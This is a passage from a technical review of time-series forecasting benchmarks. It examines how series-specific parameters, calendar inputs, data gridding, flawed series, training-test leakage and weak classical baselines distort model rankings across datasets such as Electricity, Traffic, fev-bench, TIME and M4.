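The experiments used the Electricity, Traffic, Weather and Solar datasets, the last of which contains the output of 137 photovoltaic plants every 10 minutes. The comparisons with series-specific parameters and calendar inputs used 96 past steps to forecast the next 96, with fixed hyperparameters and results averaged over three random seeds.

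The first change concerned the short list of numbers that some models learn for each series, on top of the parameters that all series share. On Electricity, these numbers can store a customer's habits. Crossformer and TimeMixer have parameters of this kind and iTransformer does not. In TimeMixer they are inside the normalisation step, and Moretti and colleagues found that readers often have to examine a model's code to learn which type it is. They removed these parameters from the first two models and added them to iTransformer. These are the MSEs on Electricity:

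| Model | As designed | With series-specific parameters | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossformer | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.180 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.154 |

The three models rank differently in each column. iTransformer is last when the models are run as designed, first when all three have the extra parameters, and second when none do. Its 0.002 lead over Crossformer in the middle column is small, but its order relative to TimeMixer clearly changes. iTransformer and TimeMixer also switch order on Weather.

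The extra parameters don't always help. On the Traffic dataset, they raise iTransformer's error from 0.409 to 0.435. The 862 road sensors all measure the same quantity, so a model may gain more from treating them alike.

The contrast is even stronger for plain linear regression. In a separate test with 336 past steps, Moretti and colleagues compared ten models after tuning the neural networks. On Weather, regression with one set of weights for all 21 variables came last, with an MSE of 0.174. Regression with separate weights for each variable came first, with 0.144, ahead of TimeMixer (0.147) and PatchTST (0.148). It also came first at the three longer horizons. The variables in Weather are physical quantities that behave differently, and this was the only one of the ten models that treated each variable separately. On Traffic, the regression with separate weights came last.

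Even the win on Weather depends on the error measure. By MAE, the regression with separate weights was only eighth of the ten.

A model that learns separate parameters for each customer has none for a new customer, while a model that shares all its parameters can be applied to new customers directly. The two therefore differ in what they can do as well as in accuracy, and an average score doesn't show which users could use the better-scoring model.

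### Calendar inputs and removed components

Some models also receive the time of day and the day of the week for each step. In the original code, iTransformer gets these calendar inputs, but PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer don't. Moretti and colleagues ran all four models with and without the inputs.

On Solar, the original versions of iTransformer and PatchTST have MSEs of 0.197 and 0.225, so iTransformer appears to be 12% better. Nearly all of that gap comes from calendar inputs, which only iTransformer originally had. When both models have them, PatchTST's MSE falls to 0.196, which is about equal to iTransformer's. When neither does, iTransformer's MSE rises to 0.221, only 0.004 below PatchTST's.

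The effect of calendar inputs varies a lot by dataset and model. They lowered the error of a standard Transformer on Traffic by 13%, from 0.479 to 0.417, probably because a 96-hour window is too short to cover Traffic's weekly cycle. Crossformer did slightly worse with them on the same dataset, and DLinear got no benefit from them on Weather.

The group then removed iTransformer's main feature, its attention across variables. Moretti and colleagues replaced this attention with a simple feedforward layer that treats each variable alone:

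| Dataset | MSE with attention | MSE without attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| Weather | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Traffic | 0.393 | 0.390 |
| Solar | 0.208 | 0.194 |

Attention made almost no difference on three datasets and made the forecasts worse on Solar. In the group's comparison of five models that relate variables to one another, iTransformer came last on Solar. Without its attention it would have come fourth. Experiments with longer windows and horizons showed a similar pattern. iTransformer may still deserve a good place on a leaderboard, but these results suggest that attention across variables isn't what earns it on such datasets. (They say less about data in which the variables strongly influence each other. On the simulated chaotic systems that Abdelmalak and colleagues used, a model that relates variables was clearly the best.)

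With the inputs equalised and the settings tuned, most of the differences between networks also shrank. On Electricity with 336 past steps, a simple multilayer network, a convolutional network, two Transformers and TimeMixer all scored 0.129 or 0.130. PatchTST was better, at 0.125, and its lead was larger on Traffic, where it scored 0.345 and the next model scored 0.362. So Moretti and colleagues' conclusion that simple designs match the best ones is a little too strong at this horizon. At the three longer horizons on Traffic, though, the standard Transformer had a slightly lower error than PatchTST.

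Testing each model exactly as its developers released it is right for someone who plans to download a model and run it unchanged, but the resulting ranking can mislead people who would adapt a model or design a new one. Calendar inputs are easy to add to PatchTST, so a user who rejects it because of the 12% gap on Solar has drawn the wrong lesson from the ranking. Researchers who build their next model around attention across variables because iTransformer ranked well could lose much more time. The argument for always testing released versions is that inputs and series-specific parameters are part of a model, and Moretti and colleagues discuss a version of it. Its supporters can point to ImageNet in image recognition and the M competitions in forecasting, where comparing whole systems led to real progress. Moretti and colleagues also propose a form on which developers would declare their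 choices of inputs and series-specific parameters.

The experiments keep hyperparameters fixed, which isolates the effect of calendar inputs. But the best settings with those inputs may not be the best without them, so tuning both versions could narrow some of the gaps. Four datasets are also too few to show how often such reversals happen.

### Forcing readings onto a regular grid

Some preprocessing happens before any researcher downloads a benchmark. Forecasting datasets normally have one value per hour, day or other fixed interval, but many measurements aren't recorded that way. A hospital monitor may record a patient's heart rate every second, while a laboratory tests the patient's blood only when a doctor asks for it. To turn these records into an hourly dataset, someone has to average the heart rate within each hour and fill in the missing hourly values for the blood test.

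A common way to fill the gaps is to repeat the last measurement until the next one arrives. Suppose the blood value is 4.0 at 6:00 and 5.0 at 18:00. The hourly series is then 4.0 from 6:00 to 17:00 and 5.0 from 18:00 onwards. At 10:00, a model predicts 4.0 for each of the next 12 hours. It is exactly right for seven hours and off by 1.0 for five, so its MAE is 0.42. The only real measurement in those 12 hours is the one at 18:00, where the error is 1.0. The filling rule produced the other 11 targets, so a model can lower its MAE by reproducing that rule.

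Drawing a straight line between the two measurements would instead put information about the future into the model's input, because the filled value at 10:00 would depend on the result from 18:00.

In *Towards Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on Native Scientific Data*, a 2026 workshop paper, ODonnell, Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that aligning data to a grid makes pretrained models much less accurate, that the loss depends on the model's architecture, and that conventional benchmarks can't detect it. Because some models lose more accuracy than others, the choice of grid can affect which model ranks first, and a leaderboard that contains only the gridded data has no original version to compare it with.

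The group proposes a benchmark with data from nuclear fusion, healthcare and climate science that keeps every reading at its original time. It stores each record as a set of observations instead of a table with one row per interval, and it has four evaluation tasks. Developers of a model that requires evenly spaced inputs would have to choose a grid themselves, and any accuracy lost in the conversion would count against the model.

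## Do flawed or already-seen datasets distort the scores?

Besides gaps filled with repeated values, dataset faults include extreme outliers, series that never change and readings from broken sensors. Pretrained models add another problem, because they may have trained on the data used to test them.

### What one bad series can do

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a bad series by accident while comparing 13 forecasting methods in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*. The series, one of 47 in their Danish electricity data, records hydroelectric generation in an area that has almost none. Every reading is zero except one of 0.000001. MASE divides by the seasonal naive error on a series' history, which in this case was about 0.000000001.

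On this series, two neural networks forecast a small positive amount instead of exactly zero and got MASEs of 400 million and 60 million. These scores pushed each network's average MASE over all 47 series into the millions, although their forecasts for the other 46 were unremarkable. Ranking the models on each series led to the same conclusions with or without this series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi now drop any series whose history has fewer than three distinct values.

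Milder faults are harder to notice and can go undetected for years. Later benchmarks take much of their data from the long-horizon suite and the Monash archive. Qiao and colleagues, who built the TIME benchmark, criticise both for including series with extreme outliers or too many missing values. They also object to using the same horizons for every dataset. In the long-horizon suite, 720 steps cover five days on Weather and almost two years on Exchange.

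### How TIME screens its data

For TIME, the team looked for datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, from government portals, industrial partners, public repositories and forecasting competitions. They checked by hand that each one had a regular interval and described something worth forecasting. A program then examined every series in five steps:

1. It adds missing timestamps and moves misaligned ones to the nearest regular time.
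2. It flags series that are too short, have too many gaps or barely vary. For example, it flags a series if its five most common values make up at least half of the readings.
3. It runs the Ljung-Box test, which checks whether values are correlated with earlier ones. If it finds no correlation, the program flags the series as random noise.
4. It compares each value with the median of the surrounding window. If the gap is more than nine times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values), the program replaces the value with the last valid one.
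5. It flags pairs of series that are almost perfectly correlated.

If a window has a median of 20 and the middle half of its values lies between 18 and 22, its interquartile range is 4, and the program replaces any value below −16 or above 56. For bell-shaped data, these limits are about 12 standard deviations from the median, so the program leaves ordinary spikes unchanged.

The team then gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, the list of flags and a description of the dataset, and asked whether each deletion made sense in that field. Human reviewers made the final decision. They could remove car parks whose availability rises and falls together, because the extra series add little, but they kept correlated economic indicators because such correlations are normal in an economy.

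Gemini also suggested horizons that match the decisions people make with the forecasts. For car parks with a reading every 15 minutes, the example in the prompt uses horizons of up to four hours for drivers looking for a space, a day for commuters and a week to cover the weekly cycle. For hourly wind speed, the longest horizon is also a week, because later hourly forecasts would be little better than noise.

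This screening removes broken data more reliably than unpredictable data. Bitcoin and oil prices passed the noise test and are in TIME because each day's price is usually close to the previous day's, even though the daily changes are very hard to predict. The outlier rule runs over the whole series, including the part used for testing, so it can remove a genuine extreme event from the score. Qiao and colleagues chose the wide limit to make this rare. They did not compare models on the same data before and after screening, so the experiments don't show how much the faults had distorted earlier rankings.

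### Results on the new datasets

Qiao and colleagues tested 12 pretrained models on 98 tasks from the 50 datasets. They divided each model's error on each task by the seasonal naive forecast's error and took the geometric mean of the ratios. On MASE, Chronos-2 ranked first with 0.662, followed by TimesFM-2.5 with 0.669 and TiRex with 0.683.

Six models that are also on fev-bench ranked, by CRPS, in the order Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex, Toto-1.0, Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-Bolt. Their order by probabilistic win rate on fev-bench is the same, except that TiRex is ahead of TimesFM-2.5. If flawed or leaked data had determined the fev-bench order, new data would probably have changed it more.

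Many of TIME's datasets are new to benchmarks but not recent. One contains a British retailer's sales from 2009 to 2011, and another mostly covers American commodity production in the early and mid-20th century. Three are simulated. An Australian ocean-monitoring network supplies 13 of the 50 datasets, and with three horizons each, they make up 39 of the 98 tasks. A model that forecasts currents and water temperatures well therefore has a large advantage in the overall score.

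Like QuitoBench, TIME also reports results by the pattern in a series, using seven properties such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. For six of them, a series counts as "strong" if its value is above the median of the whole benchmark. These are TIME's MASE ratios for series with weak and strong seasonality, where lower is better:

| Model | Weak seasonality | Strong seasonality |
| --- | --- | --- |
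| Chronos-2 | 0.654 | 0.565 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.664 | 0.588 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.677 | 0.621 |
| TiRex | 0.674 | 0.627 |
| Toto-1.0 | 0.671 | 0.650 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Moirai (first version) | 0.718 | 0.846 |

The models differ much more on strongly seasonal series. TiRex, which ranks third overall, is behind Moirai-2.0 on these series and behind Toto-1.0 on weakly seasonal ones. Qiao and colleagues note that the rankings by pattern differ from the overall ranking and conclude that the level of averaging matters.

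The mix of data probably explains much of the mismatch. The pattern results give every series equal weight, and 4,677 of the 6,625 series (71%) record processor use on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each virtual machine has three series, for its average, minimum and maximum use. The table above therefore mostly reflects cloud computing data, while Azure accounts for only three of the 98 tasks in the overall ranking.

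Qiao and colleagues also warn that a flat, cautious forecast can score well on a volatile series. In one of their examples, TimesFM-2.5 has a MASE of 0.66 but misses the series' spikes completely. Their website shows the forecasts next to the data so users can check for this.

### Training on the test data

Even a clean dataset gives a misleading score if a model trained on it. In *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced which datasets the developers of 22 foundation models had used for training and testing. They found no sign that any team had tested a model on its own training data. However, the teams had divided the public datasets differently, so one model's training data was often another's test data. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the 22 models.

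An evaluator comparing two models only needs datasets that neither has trained on, so the 94% figure doesn't mean that 94% of published results are wrong. But a leaderboard with dozens of pretrained models has very few datasets that are new to all of them.

It can also be hard to tell whether two datasets are the same. The training data for Chronos includes solar power output from every US state, at five-minute and hourly intervals. GIFT-Eval tests on the Alabama part of this data at four intervals, obtained from a different repository. The TiRex and Toto teams excluded the dataset as a precaution, and the TiRex team noted that it was difficult to check whether the data were identical. Different datasets can also be mistaken for duplicates. For example, two collections contain ride-hailing data from the same source and year, but one has Uber's trips and the other has Lyft's.

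For fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues ask people who submit a pretrained model to state, for each task, whether the model trained on any part of that dataset at the same frequency. Training on the earlier part counts, because the model would no longer be forecasting an unfamiliar series. Training on the same data at another frequency does not count, so a model trained on hourly ETT readings is treated as new to the daily ETT task, even though each daily value summarises 24 hours of readings from its training data.

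This system depends on honest and careful reporting. The alternative is to detect from a model's behaviour what it trained on, which Shchur and colleagues say is still an open research problem. They add that TIME will face the same difficulty, because developers can train future models on its public datasets.

Judging by the win rates on fev-bench, undetected leakage on ten of its 100 tasks could easily reorder the middle of the table but would be unlikely to change the leader. If TabPFN-TS had trained on ten tasks and so beat every rival there, instead of winning its usual 69.7% of comparisons, its overall win rate would rise to 72.7%, enough to overtake Toto-1.0 at 72.5%. Chronos-2, the leader, has a larger margin. If leakage had given it a perfect record on ten tasks where it would otherwise have won half its comparisons, its win rate without leakage would be 86.4% instead of 91.4%, still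 ahead of TiRex at 83.3%.

### Learning the future from other series

A model can also benefit from leakage without seeing any of the test series. Suppose developers train a model on the German stock index for 2020, and an evaluator tests it on the American S&P 500 for the same year. Both series include the COVID-19 crash, so the model may have learned its shape from the German data, which no real forecaster could have had in February 2020.

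Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on transport in Madrid. One model trained on metro, bus, road and train use up to one cut-off date. The other also trained on the later bus, road and train data, but not the later metro data. On the metro test period, the first model had an MAE of 439 and the second had an MAE of 248, which is 43% lower. This is close to a worst case, because all the training series were strongly related to the test series.

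Meyer and colleagues then tried a more realistic mixture. They trained a small Transformer on 484 series, including seven national stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500 in 2020. In one version the indices covered 2015 to 2019, and in the other they covered 2016 to 2020. In the second version, only about 1,600 of the 205,859 training observations overlapped in time with the test data. The researchers trained each version ten times with different random seeds and measured the MAE in index points:

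| Period in 2020 | Index data to 2019 | Index data to 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to May 1 | 216.9 | 190.2 |
| After May 1 | 108.3 | 108.7 |

During the crash, the model with the later data had a 12% lower average error and did better with eight of the ten seeds. Its results ranged from 5% worse to 37% better depending on the seed, and after May 1 there was no average gain. The seven indices also include the Dow Jones, whose 30 large companies are all in the S&P 500 too. The result shows that a small overlap can matter, but Meyer and colleagues chose an event and a target that would make the effect visible. They say the size of the effect in real foundation models is still largely unknown.

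This kind of leakage could favour newer models on any benchmark with a fixed test period, because developers can train them on more recent data. Qiao and colleagues interpret the steady progress of newer models on TIME as real improvement, but some of it could come from training data that cover the same months as the test data, even if the test data come from a source the models haven't seen.

### Forecasting before the answers exist

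Collecting every forecast before the event is the surest way to exclude both kinds of leakage. In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this with public data that update continuously, such as weather readings, river levels and Bitcoin prices. For a month in 2026, they ran eight pretrained models and four classical methods on the ten of their 17 datasets that were reliably available.

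Wen and colleagues report that the live ranking nearly reverses the static ones. Chronos-2 ranks first by CRPS on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, ahead of TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. In the live test, Moirai-2.0 had the best average rank of the 12 methods, 2.30, followed by Toto-1.0 with 2.95. Chronos-2 had 7.25 and TimesFM-2.5 had 9.20, worse than the classical method ARIMA. They conclude that static benchmarks don't capture how well models cope with changing conditions.

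Their detailed results suggest a different explanation. The table compares CRPS with MAPE, the average percentage error, for two of the datasets:

| Model | Bitcoin, MAPE | Bitcoin, CRPS | Potomac river, MAPE | Potomac river, CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos-2 | 1.0% | 0.112 | 0.9% | 0.139 |
| TiRex | 1.0% | 0.118 | 0.7% | 0.139 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.0% | 0.136 | 0.8% | 0.172 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.5% | 0.100 | 1.1% | 0.114 |
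| Moirai-2.0 | 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.9% | 0.008 |
| Toto-1.0 | 1.1% | 0.010 | 1.0% | 0.010 |
| Sundial | 2.0% | 0.018 | 0.8% | 0.007 |

On the Potomac, Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0 have the same percentage error, but Chronos-2's CRPS is 17 times higher. CRPS is about as large as the percentage error for Moirai-2.0, Toto-1.0 and Sundial, but roughly seven to twenty times larger for Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and the seasonal naive forecast. Differences in forecasting skill are unlikely to produce such a clean split. The two groups' scores were probably calculated on different scales or different sets of forecasts.

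Wen and colleagues also compare each pair of models only on forecasts that both completed, and the reversal then disappears. By CRPS, Chronos-2 wins 63.4% of its comparisons, TiRex 61.5% and Moirai-2.0 54.6%. These figures come from their latest snapshot, which may cover a slightly different period. The top two still match those on the static benchmarks, so LiveHouse-TS is weak evidence that static rankings fail on future data.

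Wen and colleagues also ranked the models by CRPS in each of four consecutive weeks, and the lead moved among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. They take this as a sign that no model dominates as conditions change. But if four models were equally good and chance picked the leader each week, the lead would change at least once in 98% of four-week periods.

The ten datasets contain one series each, and two of them record the air temperature in Shanghai. With so few series, one surprising week for Bitcoin or one storm could easily change which model leads. Confidence intervals for each week would help separate noise from real change, and so would a much longer record in which the same model did well whenever similar conditions returned.

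### Familiar kinds of data

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested the 13 methods on data from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model they used. They started all forecasts on January 1. For each group of series, the table compares the best pretrained model's MASE with the best classical method's.

| Data | Series | Test period | Best pretrained model's MASE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 14 days | 25.8% lower |
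| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | 28.4% lower |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 8 months | 16.9% lower |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 hours | 12.5% lower |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 hours | 12.6% lower |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 hours | 10.6% higher |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 days | no significant difference |

They expected the pretrained models to gain most on series with a particular pattern, but neither the strength of the seasonality nor the amount of noise explained the differences. The training data matched the differences better. TimesFM's developers describe its training data as mostly Wikipedia page views, about 100 billion data points up to late 2023, and the largest gains were on Wikipedia. These models could not have memorised page views from 2026, but TimesFM had been trained on many similar series.

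To test this idea, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series. All six forecast the same series, so a series that is easy for everyone gives no model an advantage. The two TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places better than the three Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 places better on the other data. With 2,254 series, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. TimesFM's advantage would be greater on a randomly chosen Wikipedia series than on a randomly chosen series from the other data about 57% of the time.

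Familiarity with Wikipedia also can't explain most of the pretrained models' gain there, unless the others had trained heavily on it too. On the daily data, MASE is 21% lower for Chronos-2 than for the best classical method, and 26% lower for TimesFM-3, the newest TimesFM model. On the monthly data, Chronos-2 and the TimesFM models are level. The gain is largest on the weekly data, partly because the classical methods ran without a yearly cycle. Including one would have made the search for the best settings take too much memory.

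The short test period makes the results for individual domains uncertain. All the hourly forecasts cover only January 1, a public holiday, and January 2. The classical method Theta had the lowest error on Danish electricity, but the leading pretrained models were statistically tied with it. The order might have been different on an ordinary working day.

The experiment doesn't show whether TimesFM is better on Wikipedia because it trained on page views or because its design happens to suit series with sudden bursts of attention. Developers could find out by training the same network with and without the Wikipedia data. The cause matters little to someone who forecasts web traffic, because the advantage is real either way. But a leaderboard could mislead someone with factory data if it includes many kinds of series that its top model trained on, even if every test value is new.

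## How large are reported gains over well-tuned simple methods?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's best pretrained models had errors up to 28% lower than those of the best classical methods. The size of such a gain depends on which simple method a researcher compares against and how well they run it.

### Linear models on the long-horizon suite

By 2022, Transformers held the top places on the long-horizon suite. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared them with several one-layer linear models, including DLinear. A one-layer linear model multiplies each past value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. According to *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026), the linear models beat the Transformers on all nine datasets, often by a wide margin.

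The margin varied by dataset. Averaged over the four horizons, DLinear's published MSE on ETTh1 is 0.423, against 0.498 for FEDformer, one of the Transformers of that period. On ETTh2 the two are nearly equal, at 0.431 and 0.437. Saqur and colleagues got 0.494 when they ran DLinear on ETTh2, and another team got 0.563, both worse than FEDformer's 0.437. On ETTh1, DLinear beats FEDformer in the published results and in both reruns.

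Models such as PatchTST and iTransformer restored some confidence in attention after 2022. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) accepts that self-attention can work for forecasting, but argues that plain feedforward networks are enough on current benchmark datasets.

### How few parameters a linear model needs

Ait Yahia and colleagues tested how much of a linear model's accuracy comes just from using the cycle length. They again used ridge regression on 720 past steps.

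For a 96-hour forecast on ETTh1, the full linear model has a separate weight for every pair of past hour and future hour, which makes 720 × 96 = 69,120 weights. The smaller version, which is the idea behind SparseTSF, works like this:

1. Cut the 720 past hours into 30 days of 24 hours.
2. To forecast nine o'clock on a future day, use only the 30 past values at nine o'clock.
3. Learn one weight for each pair of past day and future day. Four future days need 30 × 4 = 120 weights.
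4. Use the same 120 weights for every hour of the day.

These are the test MSEs, compared with the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last day, except on Exchange, where it repeats the last value.

| Dataset | Horizon | Seasonal naive | Small linear model (weights) | Full linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.512 | 0.371 (120) | 0.373 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.655 | 0.426 (900) | 0.434 |
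| Electricity | 96 | 0.321 | 0.140 (120) | 0.133 |
| Traffic | 96 | 1.217 | 0.393 (120) | 0.385 |
| ETTm2 | 96 | 0.263 | 0.198 (30) | 0.162 |
| Weather | 96 | 0.317 | 0.214 (30) | 0.168 |
| Exchange | 96 | 0.081 | 0.105 (120) | 0.084 |

On ETTh1, a model with 120 weights does as well as one with 69,120. The smaller model's error is 28% below that of the seasonal naive forecast, which copies the last day. At this horizon, it does badly on ETTm2 and Weather, where readings come every 10 or 15 minutes and recent values matter more than values from the same time on earlier days. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that a shorter cycle length brings its error down to about the full model's.

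The Exchange dataset has no stable cycle, and no linear model in the test beat repeating the last value when forecasting 96 or 720 days ahead. Saqur and colleagues report that a series of deep-learning papers compared their models on long exchange-rate forecasts only with other neural networks, although a naive forecast beat all of them.

A weak version of the naive forecast can also exaggerate a gain. On Traffic, the small linear model's error is 68% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. But that forecast repeats the last 24 hours four times, so on a Sunday night it predicts four more Sundays. Road traffic has a strong weekly cycle, so repeating the last week would probably have been much harder to beat.

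Neural networks have a small advantage over linear models on this suite when every model receives the same 720 past steps. Ait Yahia and colleagues reprint a comparison run by the developers of PhaseFormer, a small attention model. The best of three networks beat the best of three linear models by 6% on Traffic, 4% on Electricity, 3% on ETTm1 and 2% on Weather. The best network and the best linear model were level on ETTh1 and ETTm2, and FITS, a linear model, had the lowest error on ETTh2.

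### Do periodic datasets hide the differences?

Saqur and colleagues argue that the choice of datasets explains results like these. Electricity use, road traffic and temperature follow daily, weekly or yearly cycles, which on the long-horizon suite continue from the training months into the test months. Such a series can be written as a repeating part plus a slower trend. Any method that reproduces the repeating part gets most of the forecast right, so a large network has little left to gain. They conclude that small improvements on the suite are weak evidence of how a method will perform on series with sudden breaks, changing volatility or no cycle.

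The evidence comes from running autoregression, a 1951 method that predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. The table gives its mean squared error (MSE) on the four ETT datasets, averaged over the four horizons. LLM4TS is an adapted language model, and TimesFM is the 2024 version, which forecast without training on these datasets.

| Dataset | Autoregression | LLM4TS | TimesFM | PatchTST, scores in *Seeking SOTA* | PatchTST, 720 past steps |
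| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1 | 0.396 | 0.404 | 0.479 | 0.507 | 0.420 |
| ETTh2 | 0.340 | 0.333 | 0.403 | 0.391 | 0.344 |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.343 | 0.429 | 0.402 | 0.354 |
| ETTm2 | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.335 | 0.290 | 0.251 |

Autoregression is at or near the top on all four datasets, which supports the argument. But Saqur and colleagues copied most rivals' scores from other papers, and their scores for PatchTST are poor. Weak scores for a rival can exaggerate the advantage of a classical method, just as they can for a new network. Autoregression's error is 11% to 22% lower than PatchTST's by those scores. Compared with the scores that Ait Yahia and colleagues reprint for PatchTST with 720 past steps, autoregression is 6% better on ETTh1 and within about 1% on the other three datasets.

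The pretrained models on TIME differed more on strongly seasonal series than on weakly seasonal ones, so strong cycles do not always make models perform equally well. The argument fits the long-horizon suite best, because that suite has few datasets and their cycles are very regular.

### Weak versions of classical methods

Rob Hyndman, the statistician who co-invented MASE, makes a related complaint about foundation models in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026). He draws on a 2024 critique by Christoph Bergmeir, a co-author of *Seeking SOTA*, who checked published results and found that researchers often implemented the statistical methods poorly, left them out or chose them selectively. Hyndman considers this the biggest problem Bergmeir identified. He says papers routinely compare a new model with untuned classical methods, or with a single method when the strong baseline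 was a combination of several.

Saqur and colleagues give an example of the second fault. The N-BEATS results on the M4 competition, a 2018 contest on many thousands of real series, came from averaging many networks. A later paper compared its model with a single N-BEATS network, on the grounds that this was fairer.

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) reports an average MASE over 30 datasets of about 0.9 for the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt, compared with 1.64 for ARIMA, a classical method that extends autoregression, and 1.71 for exponential smoothing. That is an apparent gain of 45% over ARIMA, but the naive forecast scored 1.41, better than both classical methods. On fev-bench, by contrast, automatic ARIMA has an error 11% below the seasonal naive forecast's. Either the classical methods failed badly on a few datasets, which would dominate an arithmetic mean, or they were set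 up poorly. Either way, the 45% gain is weak evidence of how Chronos-Bolt compares with a classical method that works. The paper argues that a foundation model should have to beat the best of several classical methods that take little compute, because each of the four it ran was the best of them on at least six datasets.

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It compares TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, with the forecasts contestants submitted to the M4 competition in 2018, using 1,000 of M4's monthly series. M4's own score averages a model's SMAPE and MASE after dividing each by the same measure for a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Lower scores are better.

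| Method | Score | TimesFM-3's error compared with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theta | 0.926 | 7% lower |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.900 | 4% lower |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 | 3% lower |
| Average of those three forecasts | 0.868 | 1% lower |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | |
| M4 winner | 0.848 | 2% higher |
| M4 runner-up | 0.831 | 4% higher |

The M4 winner is a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and the runner-up, FFORMA, combines forecasts according to the features of each series. A paper could report a 7% gain if Theta were its only baseline, but no gain if it also included the leading M4 entries. Using the average of three classical forecasts as a baseline takes one line of code and removes most of the gain.

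If anything, the comparison probably favours TimesFM-3, since the M4 data have been public for years and Ebrahim and colleagues can't rule out that some of them were in its training data. Their sample contains only series with at least 120 months of history. When they gave every method only the last 24 months, TimesFM-3 did better, with a MASE of 1.046, compared with 1.096 for the average of the three classical methods and 1.175 for ARIMA.

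### Gains on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

On the large benchmarks, recent foundation models do have a substantial lead over classical methods. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, report these results on the 100 tasks of fev-bench, using MASE:

| Model | Type | Skill score | Win rate | Median run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos-2 | pretrained | 35.5% | 88.8% | 0.8 s |
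| TiRex | pretrained | 30.0% | 79.8% | 0.2 s |
| CatBoost | trained on each task | 23.7% | 54.9% | 29.3 s |
| TFT | trained on each task | 20.5% | 48.9% | 827.2 s |
| Statistical ensemble | classical | 15.7% | 47.2% | 148.6 s |
| Automatic ARIMA | classical | 11.2% | 37.5% | 19.5 s |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | classical | 2.3% | 34.5% | 3.5 s |

By these skill scores, Chronos-2's error is about 23% lower than the statistical ensemble's (64.5% of the baseline's error, against 84.3%). Hyndman's objection about single methods doesn't apply here, because the ensemble combines classical methods.

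Two features of the comparison make the gap look slightly larger than it would be for a forecaster choosing between the two. The ensemble failed to finish 11 of the 100 tasks and received the seasonal naive score on those. If it had done as well on them as on the other 89, its skill score would be about 17.5%. Chronos-2 also uses related series and extra inputs such as prices. Ansari and colleagues found that its skill score drops by 4.1 points without them. With both adjustments, Chronos-2's error is still about 17% lower than the ensemble's.

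Chronos-2's MASE is 15% lower than that of CatBoost, the strongest simple method on that metric. This gap is much larger than the 0% to 6% between neural networks and linear models on the long-horizon suite. Hyndman lists lower computing needs among the reasons to prefer classical methods, but in this test the ensemble took almost 200 times as long as Chronos-2, which ran on a GPU. Theta (3.2 seconds) and a few others are still fast.

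On GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2's MASE is 30% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, and its quantile loss (the measure for probabilistic forecasts) is 51% lower. These figures don't measure gains over classical methods in general, though they are easy to misread that way. On fev-bench, the statistical ensemble gains 16 points over the same baseline, compared with 35 for Chronos-2.

*Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that carefully tuned ordinary linear regression does well on GIFT-Eval too, beating the pretrained Chronos Base and many deep-learning models, including iTransformer. The paper argues that baselines such as the seasonal naive forecast and DLinear set a low bar, and concludes that benchmarks need stronger baselines and more datasets with non-linear patterns.

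A win over Chronos Base shows that some early claims for foundation models relied on weak baselines, but linear regression may not match the current top models. Chronos Base is from the first Chronos family, released in 2024, and Chronos-Bolt and then Chronos-2 have replaced it. The description of the 2025 NeurIPS workshop *Recent Advances in Time Series Foundation Models* called the evidence mixed. Foundation models did better on GIFT-Eval, statistical methods beat deep learning on single-variable series in OpenTS, and models trained on each dataset performed about as well as pretrained ones on FoundTS.

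For monthly or less frequent data with a short history, Ansari and colleagues advise users to compare Chronos-2 with statistical methods, which may be competitive.

### TimesFM-3 on series that nobody had seen

Ebrahim and colleagues simulated their own data from nine processes, so no model could have trained on the series. Five of the nine follow formulas that ARIMA or exponential smoothing can represent exactly, and a sixth does too, except that its volatility changes. The other three are a level that jumps once, growth that flattens out, and intermittent demand, in which most values are zero.

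For each process they produced 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 steps), or 7,200 series across all processes. They fixed the processes, error measures and tests in writing before producing any forecasts. Every method then forecast the next 12 steps of each series.

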